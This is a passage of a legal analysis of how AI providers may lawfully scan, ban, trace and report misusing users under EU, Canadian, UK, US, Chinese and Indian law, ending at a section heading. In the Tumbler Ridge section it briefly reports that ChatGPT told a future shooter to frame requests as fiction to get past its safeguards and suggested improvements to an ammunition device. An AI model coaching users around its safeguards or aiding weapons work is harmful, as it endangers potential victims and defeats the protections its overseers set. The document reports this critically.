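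An AI provider cannot use the EU AI Act's logging rules to justify keeping every chat. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, and even for most high-risk systems the Act requires a record of relevant events, not the full text of conversations. The six-month minimum for keeping logs also does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Under the Transparency Code, signatories must delete output logs once they have served their purpose, while China sets minimum retention periods for some logs.

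The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in an American court. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and API outputs (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, 2025). The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

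The order covered personal accounts, Team accounts and ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt, and that zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

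Under the GDPR, a foreign court order is a weak reason to keep data. The legal obligation basis and the matching exception to the right to erasure cover only obligations under EU or member state law. OpenAI could still have relied on its legitimate interest in defending itself, since the exception for legal claims isn't limited to European courts. But that exception covers only data the claim needs, and most of the deleted chats can't have had anything to do with newspaper articles.

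The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by the parties and filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to preserve the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Without an order requiring it, OpenAI had no apparent reason to keep those users' deleted chats.

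Some European users may still be affected. OpenAI agreed to preserve the logs of accounts associated with about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users are, and the publishers can ask for more. Most of the domains look like news sites, and two have Spanish addresses. OpenAI didn't mention this exception in its public statement about the deal.

### Erasure requests from people under investigation

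Suppose one of the 40 phishing accounts' holders asks the provider to erase everything. The GDPR has no general exception for security or fraud prevention, so the provider needs one of three answers:

- The data are still necessary. Article 17 requires erasure when the purpose has ended, and an active investigation hasn't ended.
- The provider has compelling grounds that override the person's objection. While it considers the objection it may have to restrict its use of the data, but Article 18 still lets it store them and use them to protect another person's rights, such as those of the phishing victims.
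- It needs the data for a legal claim. A banned customer might sue to get the account back, or the impersonated bank might sue the gang. The mere possibility that somebody might sue some day would justify keeping everything, so the provider should be able to name the dispute it expects.

None of these answers lets the provider keep everything in the account. It could keep the phishing emails, the payment code and the connection records, but it would have to delete the same user's questions about a tax form. If it investigates and finds no misuse, it no longer has a reason to refuse and should erase the rest.

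A provider's reply to a deletion request can reveal that it is investigating the person who made the request. A provider that refuses to delete data must explain why without delay, and within a month at most, and tell the person how to complain. It cannot claim to have deleted everything when it hasn't. National law may allow it to withhold the reason to protect a criminal investigation, but this varies by country. In practice, the provider can often finish its inquiry and close the accounts before the deadline, and it then has less need to keep the investigation secret.

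The gang's targets have rights over the same records. A woman whose name and address appear in the phishing prompts can ask the provider to erase them, and the provider can usually mask her details without losing the evidence. If she instead needs the data for her own claim against the gang, Article 18 lets her require the provider to keep them after it would otherwise have deleted them.

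## What happens when a user is banned or reported to the police?

A provider with evidence against an account can warn the user, refuse certain requests, close the account or go to the police. The GDPR restricts a ban mainly when the decision is fully automated, and it lets the banned user see most of the evidence. A report to the police needs its own legal basis, which is strong when a court has ordered disclosure, fairly strong when somebody's life is in immediate danger, and weak when the provider only suspects a crime.

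### When does software decide a ban?

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions made by software alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect that person "similarly significantly". In the leading case, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had scored her. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as the decision because banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

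An AI provider usually produces the score and closes the account itself. If its classifier closes accounts without human review, the decision is clearly automated. If staff review the accounts but follow the score nearly every time, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the decision is still automated.

It is less clear when losing an account is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, which the EDPB has endorsed, treat cancelling a contract as a legal effect. On that reading, Article 22 covers a ban on any paying subscriber. For other effects, the factors in the guidelines include whether the decision could significantly change a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time or exclude them from something.

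Courts have not set a very high bar for how significant an effect must be under Article 22. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned a mobile operator that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as an Article 22 case, although nobody had asked it whether the effect was significant enough. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X, which had temporarily made a user's account harder to find. The court gave weight to his professional use of the account.

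A banned user can open an account with a competitor in minutes, so Article 22 arguably doesn't cover a ban on somebody who asks a free chatbot for recipes. That argument is much weaker for a translator with years of saved work, or for a developer whose income depends on one model. A provider rarely knows which kind of user it is banning, so it is safer to treat every permanent ban on an individual as covered. Article 22 doesn't protect companies, so a ban on a corporate API account normally falls outside it.

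The prohibition on solely automated decisions has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Only the contract exception is likely to help, and the Working Party reads it narrowly, although it accepts that human involvement can be impractical when the volume of cases is very high. Even under an exception, the user can state their view, contest the decision and demand that a person review it. Article 22(4) also generally bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, so a classifier that infers extremist views should not close accounts by itself.

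### What a human reviewer has to do

According to the Working Party, human review must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had.

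In the phishing case, a reviewer should read the emails, check what links the accounts and consider whether the accounts might belong to a reseller with unrelated customers. She should be able to close some accounts and leave others open. Clicking "confirm" on a list of 40 account numbers with a risk score beside each would not be enough.

A provider can test its review process by counting how often reviewers disagree with the software. With the weaker classifier in the earlier example, careful reviewers would clear about 99% of the roughly 10,000 daily flags. Reviewers who confirmed half of the flags would be banning thousands of innocent people a day.

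A company of Anthropic's size could afford to have staff review every account it bans, though providers may object that there are too many. Anthropic reports that it banned about 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or roughly 7,900 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 80 people working eight-hour shifts. The number that needs careful review is probably smaller, because many of these accounts may be automated sign-ups that no real customer has used.

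Anthropic also reports about 52,000 appeals in that period, of which about 1,700 succeeded, or 3.3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because fraudsters appeal too and some innocent users switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

### What can a banned user find out?

The Austrian woman in *Dun & Bradstreet* asked how the agency had scored her. It said it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information it provided even suggested that she was creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might.

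For the phishing case, an adequate explanation might be: "We closed this account because it produced 300 emails imitating a bank, and its payment card also pays for other accounts that did the same." An innocent cardholder could reply that her employer pays for all of them, but a phisher would learn from it to use a different card.

The provider therefore has an interest in secrecy, which the judgment partly protects. The provider does not have to disclose the algorithm, so it can withhold the number of similar prompts that triggers a flag. If it believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the user may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A provider that answers every request with "we cannot discuss our security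 methods" would probably lose for the same reason.

A provider's duty to explain the logic of a decision applies when the decision is automated. If a person has properly reviewed the ban, the provider may not owe that explanation, but it must still give the user a copy of their data. *Dun & Bradstreet* confirms that the right of access includes profiles the company itself generated.

| What the user asks for | What the provider owes | What it can usually withhold |
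|---|---|---|
| The data behind the ban | Prompts, classifier scores, labels and links to other accounts | Details that identify other account holders |
| An explanation of an automated ban | The main signals and how they led to the ban | Code, weights and exact thresholds |
| Correction | Correction of a wrong label, or the user's own statement added to an incomplete record | The account itself, since a right to correct data is not a right to the service |

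### Does the Digital Services Act apply to chatbots?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, gives banned users a more direct right to know why they were banned. Under Article 17, a hosting service that closes an account over illegal or prohibited content must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which rule the user broke and how to challenge the decision.

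A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Saved chats and uploaded files fit this definition quite well. A provider could argue that storage is incidental to a chatbot and that the model, not the user, produces the answers. That argument is stronger for temporary chats than for conversations kept for years. Even if Article 17 applies, the phishers may get no explanation, because the article exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content".

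The DSA's rules on internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement cover only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. A private chat does not do that, but a feature that publishes users' images to a feed may. The additional duties for very large search engines, which could apply to a chatbot's web search, mainly concern risks to society and would not require the provider to tell banned users why they were banned.

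### Three ways a user's data can reach the police

Disclosure is easiest to justify when a European court or prosecutor validly orders the provider to hand over the phishing accounts' records, because the provider can then rely on legal obligation. It should check that the order is valid and disclose only what the order covers. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state can send orders directly to certain providers in another. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. An American order does not create a legal obligation in this sense. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises such orders only if they are based on an international agreement, although the provider may have other grounds for disclosure.

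In an emergency, the provider can rely on vital interests. For example, if a user writes that he is on his way to his former wife's house with a gun, the provider can send the police his name, the address and the relevant messages. Under Recital 46, vital interests should be a last resort when the person in danger is somebody other than the user, so the provider should first check whether a law requires the report. In Germany, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits a crime by failing to warn the authorities or the intended victim. Article 18 of the DSA also requires hosting services to report suspected offences that threaten somebody's life or safety, including offences that are likely to happen.

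Health information makes emergency reports harder. The vital interests exception for sensitive data covers only people who are unable to consent, so it does not apply to a would-be attacker who could consent but won't. The provider should therefore report the threat and leave out the user's earlier conversations about depression, unless a specific law lets it include them.

A voluntary report of suspicion has the weakest legal basis. In the phishing case, nobody's life is at risk and there is no order, so the provider has to rely on legitimate interests. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* limits this because fighting crime is not a commercial operator's own interest, and the rules on data about offences may also require a national law. Under Recital 50, however, reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases is a legitimate interest. The two are compatible if the provider reports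 a particular crime committed through its service but does not regularly send the police data on suspicious users. A provider that lost money to stolen cards could also file a complaint as a victim. Otherwise, it could tell the impersonated bank about the emails without naming the users, preserve the evidence and wait for an order.

A user may later learn of a voluntary report through an access request. Under Article 4(9) of the GDPR, authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law are not "recipients", so a provider answering an access request need not list a police force that obtained records by order. That exclusion is harder to apply to a report that the provider made on its own initiative, although national law may let the provider keep the report secret during an investigation.

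### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for staff to review. The messages referred to gun violence, and employees discussed alerting Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

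The user then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising people it has banned for violent activity did not recognise her. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public and reported it to the police.

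The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes *Mother Jones* reports that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made. If a company bans a dangerous user without telling the police, the user may be able to continue elsewhere, and the police, who could have visited the user, won't know about the chats.

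### Did Canadian privacy law prevent a report?

Canada's federal privacy law for companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally requires consent before a company discloses personal information. Section 7(3) has three exceptions that matter here:

- A company may inform a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that somebody has committed, is committing or is about to commit.
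- It may inform anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person whose data it discloses is alive, it must tell them in writing without delay.
- It may disclose information to comply with a warrant, subpoena or court order.

British Columbia's privacy law has a similar exception for compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety. None of these provisions requires a company to volunteer information to the police. The president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada told BetaKit that OpenAI was not necessarily required to do so.

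It is less clear that the law would have permitted a report in June 2025. Writing about violence to a chatbot is not necessarily an offence. If the reviewers saw no credible plan, OpenAI would have struggled to show reasonable grounds to believe that a crime was about to happen, or that there was an emergency eight months before the attack. But the reviewers may have misjudged the messages, in which case the exceptions could have applied. Outsiders can't tell without the full conversations.

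### What changed after the shooting

Two weeks after the attack, federal ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

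This policy would probably catch more attackers, but it is harder to justify legally. The fewer details a report contains about a planned attack, the harder it is to call the situation an emergency under PIPEDA or an imminent threat to life under the GDPR.

No official finding has settled whether OpenAI should have reported her. Four Canadian privacy regulators published findings on ChatGPT in May (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002*, 2026), but they had opened that investigation in 2023. The federal commissioner called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue", according to paNOW, a Canadian news site.

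In June, British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation specifically about the shooter. It concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

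Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). An AI safety advocate quoted in the article said the bill's effectiveness would depend on its details, which would also determine when a protocol must involve the police.

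Privacy law has not kept the conversations secret either. Victims, their families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California, and OpenAI asked the court to seal the chat logs. A federal judge mostly refused on 3 December 2026, The Canadian Press reports. She found that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, that the province opposed sealing, and that OpenAI had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

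### Missed threats and false reports

A simple calculation shows why people disagree about the threshold for reporting. Let p be the chance that a user would carry out an attack, q the chance that a report would stop it, L the harm of the attack, and C the harm of reporting a harmless user. A report does more good than harm if p × q × L is greater than (1 − p) × C.

If an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary police visit, and a report has a 20% chance of stopping it, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking. Preventing eight deaths can justify even more unnecessary visits, which is why reporting seems so obviously right after a shooting.

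But the calculation treats each report separately. At that threshold, the police might make up to 2,000 visits for each real attacker. They would have less time for each visit, so q would fall. C would rise because a visit can frighten a teenager in crisis or go badly wrong, and because other users would stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they never meant to act on. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

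The value of q is also uncertain in the Tumbler Ridge case. Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* points out that the police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. The chats might have persuaded the police to act on what they already knew, or a report about messages from eight months earlier might have changed nothing.

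Critics of mandatory reporting worry mostly about volume. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor quoted in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". Michael Geist, another law professor, told BetaKit that people would hesitate to let Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots. But unlike an email service, a chatbot answers its user and may encourage a plan, so its provider arguably has more responsibility for what happens next.

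The strongest argument for regulation is that companies decide for themselves when to report a user to the police. British Columbia's premier said that they "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially without consequences for failing to meet them, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. But a duty to report every suspicion, with penalties only for missed threats, would give companies an incentive to report far too many users. A public standard for credible threats, with some protection for honest mistakes, would address the premier's objection without creating that incentive.

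Legislators would need better numbers to set such a standard. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the US clearing house in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, but software can match many abuse images to known ones, and it has no similar way to detect threats. The number of accounts banned for violence would not help much either, since it does not show how many of those users were dangerous. O'Leary promised more transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figure would be the share of these reports in which the police found a real threat, but OpenAI cannot calculate it unless the police tell it what they found.

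## What do laws outside the EU allow or require?

Outside the EU, the provider with the 40 phishing accounts mostly needs less justification to investigate them. British law now accepts crime prevention as a reason to scan without a balancing test, and American law lets companies protect their own services. Chinese law requires providers to check what users write and who they are. California, China and India also require an identifier inside AI-generated files, but it doesn't have to name the user.

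### The United Kingdom: a legal basis for preventing crime

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). A smaller group was due to start on 19 June, and some rules on the regulator's governance start later, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* (2026).

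The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests". A company that uses data for a listed purpose, such as detecting, investigating or preventing crime, need not weigh its interest against those of its users (Wiggin, *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2026). Phishing is a crime, so an AI provider can rely on this basis to scan for it. In the EU, by contrast, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* stops a commercial operator from treating helping the police as its own legitimate interest.

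The scanning must still be necessary, as in the EU, and the new basis doesn't cover everything providers look for. Training a rival model on a chatbot's answers breaks the terms of service but is not in itself a crime, so a provider that scans for copying still needs the ordinary balancing test. The Act generally relaxed the rules on automated decisions, but software alone may not make a significant decision that relies on the new basis. A person must therefore review a ban that results from a scan under that basis, at least if losing the account would significantly affect the user.

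British law also provides a way to handle sensitive data, the hardest problem for scanning in the EU. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets a company process such data to prevent or detect unlawful acts if there is a substantial public interest and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. The company must normally have a written policy on how it handles the data. Under the same Act, data about offences include data about alleged offences, a point that remains debatable in the EU. A British provider that labels a user a suspected fraudster therefore knows that the stricter rules for offence data apply, and it can try to meet the Act's condition on unlawful acts.

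The UK still requires consent for reading information from a device, as the ePrivacy Directive does, but the 2025 Act lists examples of strictly necessary access, which needs no consent. One is preventing or detecting fraud "in connection with the provision of the service requested". A check for stolen cards at sign-up clearly fits this example. Using device fingerprints to link the 40 accounts fits less clearly, because the gang prepares the fraud in the chatbot but commits it by email against outsiders.

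The British rule is stricter than some readings of the EU's in that it expressly treats collecting information that a device emits automatically as access to the device. A provider in the UK therefore cannot argue, as German regulators do, that default browser headers fall outside the rule, and even request fingerprinting may need an exemption. Fines for breaking the rule can now reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, the same as under the UK GDPR.

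### The United States: protecting the service

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Wiretap Act protects messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act protects messages that a service holds for its users.

The Wiretap Act lets a party to a communication record it. Someone who types into a chatbot on the provider's own website is probably writing to the provider, which makes the provider a party. Even if a court disagreed, the Act also lets a communications provider intercept messages when necessary for the "protection of the rights or property of the provider". Courts developed this exception in cases about telephone fraud and required a real connection between the monitoring and the threat. The connection is clear when phishers pay with stolen cards, because this costs the provider money, but weaker when they pay their bills and harm only other people.

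The US Stored Communications Act does not stop a provider from searching the data it stores. It mainly restricts disclosure. A provider may disclose the content of messages to outsiders only under an exception, such as protecting its own property or responding to an emergency that threatens someone's life. It may give account records, such as names and IP addresses, to any private company, and needs an exception only to give them to the government. The Act would therefore allow an American provider to tell a competitor who had registered the 40 accounts, which would be very hard to justify in the EU.

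It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that it did. One difficulty is that the Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to use the content for anything but storage and processing. Chats may fall outside that protection if the provider's terms let it scan them for its own purposes. Users would then have to rely on their contract and on state law.

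State law is the greater risk for a provider that supplies other businesses. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires the consent of everyone in a conversation before an outsider may listen in, and a victim can claim $5,000 per violation. Customers have used it to sue companies that supply chat and call-centre software. The dispute is usually whether the supplier is an outsider or just the business's tool, like a tape recorder. Some federal judges treat the supplier as an outsider only if it uses the conversations for its own purposes, while others do so if it is able to use them that way.

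In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google, alleging that it had used its AI to listen to and analyse their calls. Google argued that it acted only as its clients' tool. The judge let the claim proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI. This early ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

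A provider that searches messages to the bank's customer-service assistant for its own purposes is in a weaker legal position than Google was, because it actually uses the messages. If 100,000 Californians had written to the assistant, the claims could reach $500 million. The bank can remove most of the risk by telling customers, before they type anything, which AI company receives and screens their messages.

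Californian plaintiffs have also argued that scripts which collect IP addresses and device details are illegal "pen registers", a term that originally meant machines that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone. Courts disagree about whether the pen register law covers websites. Otherwise, no general American rule requires consent for device fingerprinting.

About twenty US states have general privacy acts, and these usually allow data use for fraud prevention. Virginia's act does not restrict a company's ability to prevent, detect or investigate fraud and other illegal activity. In California, a business may refuse to delete data, including a phisher's, that it needs to resist "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions", as long as the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

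Illinois's biometric privacy law has no general exception for fraud prevention, so a provider that compares a user's selfie with a passport needs the user's signed release before it measures the face. The provider must destroy the measurements once they have served their purpose, and no later than three years after its last contact with the user.

### China and India: monitoring as a duty

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of legitimate interests, but a company does not need consent for processing that a legal duty requires, and Chinese law imposes many such duties. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card, and to review inputs and outputs. Article 16 also requires them to label content and keep logs, as Conventus Law notes.

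Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal use must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. In the phishing case, the provider would therefore have to report to the authorities, whereas an EU provider could do so only voluntarily and on a weak legal basis. The same measures forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal data or unlawfully keep prompts that can identify a user. Providers have no comparable duty to scan for competitors who copy a model, so they would probably need consent or a contractual ground to do so.

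India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 mostly requires consent for processing personal data, with a short list of other permitted uses. However, most of its duties do not apply to processing done to prevent, detect or investigate offences. The timetable the government published in November 2025 gives companies until May 2027 to comply with the main provisions. Separate rules already require online intermediaries to keep removed content, and the registration details of closed accounts, for 180 days.

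The table compares the four countries on the same questions. It assumes that the provider runs its own chatbot and is looking for phishing.

| | Scan chats without consent? | Fingerprint devices without consent? | Link accounts and keep the records? | Must the output identify the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, if necessary to prevent or detect crime | Only under an exemption, such as fraud connected with the service | Yes, while necessary | No |
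| United States | Usually | Usually, though Californian lawsuits dispute it | Yes; California requires a business to disclose how long it keeps data | No |
| China | The provider must review prompts and outputs | Only if a legal duty or another ground covers it | Yes; the law requires logs, many for at least six months | No, but the provider must know who the user is |
| India | Probably | Probably; no separate device rule | Yes; 180 days for removed content and closed accounts | No |

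### What must the identifier in a file point to?

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which began as SB 942, divides provenance data into two kinds. "System provenance data" describes the type of device or service that made the content, or concerns its authenticity, and is "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". "Personal provenance data" contains personal information, or unique device or service details that could be linked to a particular user. Providers had to offer a free detection tool that displayed the system data and withheld the personal data. The definitions did not prevent providers from putting personal data into a file.

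The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 amended it on 30 September with immediate effect. The text on CalMatters (2026) no longer uses the term "personal provenance data" but keeps "system provenance data". The free tool, now called a disclosure verification tool, may not output any personal information unless the person expressly agrees, after a warning from the provider that the information "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation". SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so small providers now have the same duties (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

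Every image, video or audio file that a provider's system creates must carry a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and "a unique identifier". The Act doesn't specify what the identifier must identify. A random number for each image would satisfy the requirement, and so, apparently, would a code assigned to each user. But a user's assigned code would count as personal information, so the tool would have to hide it.

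Two other clauses limit tracing more directly. A provider may not use personal information derived from content that passes through the tool, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. So if a fraud victim uploads the badge picture to the tool, the provider cannot use a code in the picture to look up the account, because the Act does not require tracing. A separate form for reporting abuse would avoid the problem.

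The other clause forbids a provider to make access to its AI system depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this would stop an image generator from requiring an email address, payment card or passport. The legislators are unlikely to have meant to ban paid subscriptions, and a court might limit the clause to data collected for marking or checking content. But the clause names the AI system as well as the tool, and the Act lets providers restrict access only to the tool to prevent misuse. A provider that demands identity documents from every Californian user therefore seriously risks a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation.

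From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to show system provenance data and forbid them to knowingly remove it. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the amended duty, which does not require platforms to keep or display personal information. California mainly limits what the tool reveals, but Arizona legislators considered a stricter approach that would limit what goes into the file. A summary by the Arizona Legislature describes a bill that would, as far as commercially and technically reasonable, keep information about an identifiable person out of provenance data unless the user chose to include it.

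China's Labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are clearer about the identifier. Article 5 requires metadata containing the provider's name or code and a "content reference number" (translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). The accompanying mandatory standard defines this as a "unique number assigned by the generation and synthesis service provider to the content" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*). The number identifies the content, but it can still lead to the user, because the provider has logs and must know its users' real identities.

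This information is easily lost, however, because the measures require metadata but only encourage watermarks, which are more durable. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes a market in tools that remove labels, even though the measures prohibit malicious removal. The metadata also record only the most recent platform that distributed the file, which keeps costs down, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The metadata therefore would not show where a fake picture first appeared.

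India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026) published its rules on synthetic content on 10 February and gave intermediaries ten days to comply. The rules cover realistic images, audio and video but not text-only content, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. Where technically feasible, files must carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier that allows "identification of the computer resource used to generate or modify" them, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*. Indian law defines a computer resource broadly enough to include software, so the identifier can point to the AI system.

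The identifier required in India only has to reveal the tool used, though press accounts sometimes make the duty sound wider. NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark*, for example, describes a record of "who made it, when, and with what tools". The rules also require providers of these tools to warn users that a violation can lead to the disclosure of their identity to the victim. A provider would find that identity in its account records, so the file would not need to contain a name.

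### One image generator in the EU, California and China

A company that sells an image generator in all three markets may want to build it only once. The experts who led work on the marking part of the EU's Transparency Code called the European rules "aligned" with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The rules are largely aligned on the file itself, but they conflict on the user's account and the logs.

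| | EU | California | China | Can one design serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable and robust | Very hard to remove | Metadata in a fixed format | Yes, with metadata and a watermark |
| Identifier | None required | Unique, with no stated subject | Number for the content | Yes, with a number for each image |
| Visible label from the provider | Not under Article 50(2) | Not required | Required where the image could mislead, unless the user opts out | Yes, but only China needs it |
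| User's identity | Only what the purpose needs | Not a condition of access beyond what the Act needs | The provider must verify it | No |
| Logs | Delete when the purpose ends | Disclose how long data are kept | At least six months in some cases | No |

The company can include signed C2PA metadata in the file alongside the "AIGC" field that the Chinese standard prescribes. It should write the Chinese field before signing, because later changes to the file can invalidate the signature. Chinese platforms must add their own names to the field when someone uploads the picture, which may invalidate the signature. This does not put the company in breach, because the Chinese rules do not require a signature.

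California's disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and metadata alone does not meet that standard. The company can add a watermark containing a number that leads to a permanent web page with the required details. The number could use 24 bits for the minute of creation, which is enough for almost 32 years, 16 bits to distinguish images made in the same minute, and 8 bits for the version of the system. The page could decode these 48 bits without any stored record of the image or its user.

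Reading such a number is harder than matching a user's code, because every bit must be correct. If compression damages 5% of the bits at random, all 48 survive in fewer than 9% of images. The watermark therefore needs extra bits for error correction, which take up space and can reduce image quality.

Outside China, the company should not store a watermark's number next to an account. Doing so would make the number personal data in the EU and probably personal information in California. The verification tool might then have to hide it, although the Transparency Code asks signatories to show any extra information in a watermark. If the number is not linked to an account, the tool can display everything it finds. The minute of creation would still narrow a search, but only to about 7,000 images on a service that makes 10 million a day.

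For users in China, the company would add a visible label. The Chinese standard requires the label's text to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, or 52 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels square. Adding the same label everywhere would be lawful but would annoy customers elsewhere. California has dropped its rule that providers must offer a visible label. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic.

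The account system has to differ by jurisdiction. The company must verify users' identities to offer the service lawfully in China, but if it did so everywhere, it would risk breaking California's access clause and would collect more data from Europeans than it could justify.

When a Chinese user asks for a picture without the visible label, Article 9 of the Labelling Measures requires the provider to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Because this is a foreign rule, it does not justify keeping a European user's records that long. The provider would therefore need separate deletion schedules, and should store the content number with the verified account only in the Chinese logs.

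Providers in China already normally run separate domestic and overseas services, and they must file with the regulator before launching a public AI service in China. OCPL reports that ByteDance's Dreamina adds a visible watermark for free users but not for subscribers, and that ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, omits it by default. Users in China can reach the overseas version through a VPN, which hides their location.

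## Which designs can trace misuse lawfully?

A provider in the EU can trace most organised phishing lawfully if it stores little data and lets few people read it. Several designs help, but each makes some misuse harder to detect. None makes tracing anonymous, because a successful trace identifies somebody's account. A provider will therefore usually combine designs, and it still needs a legal basis for the combination.

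### Scoring every chat but storing only a few

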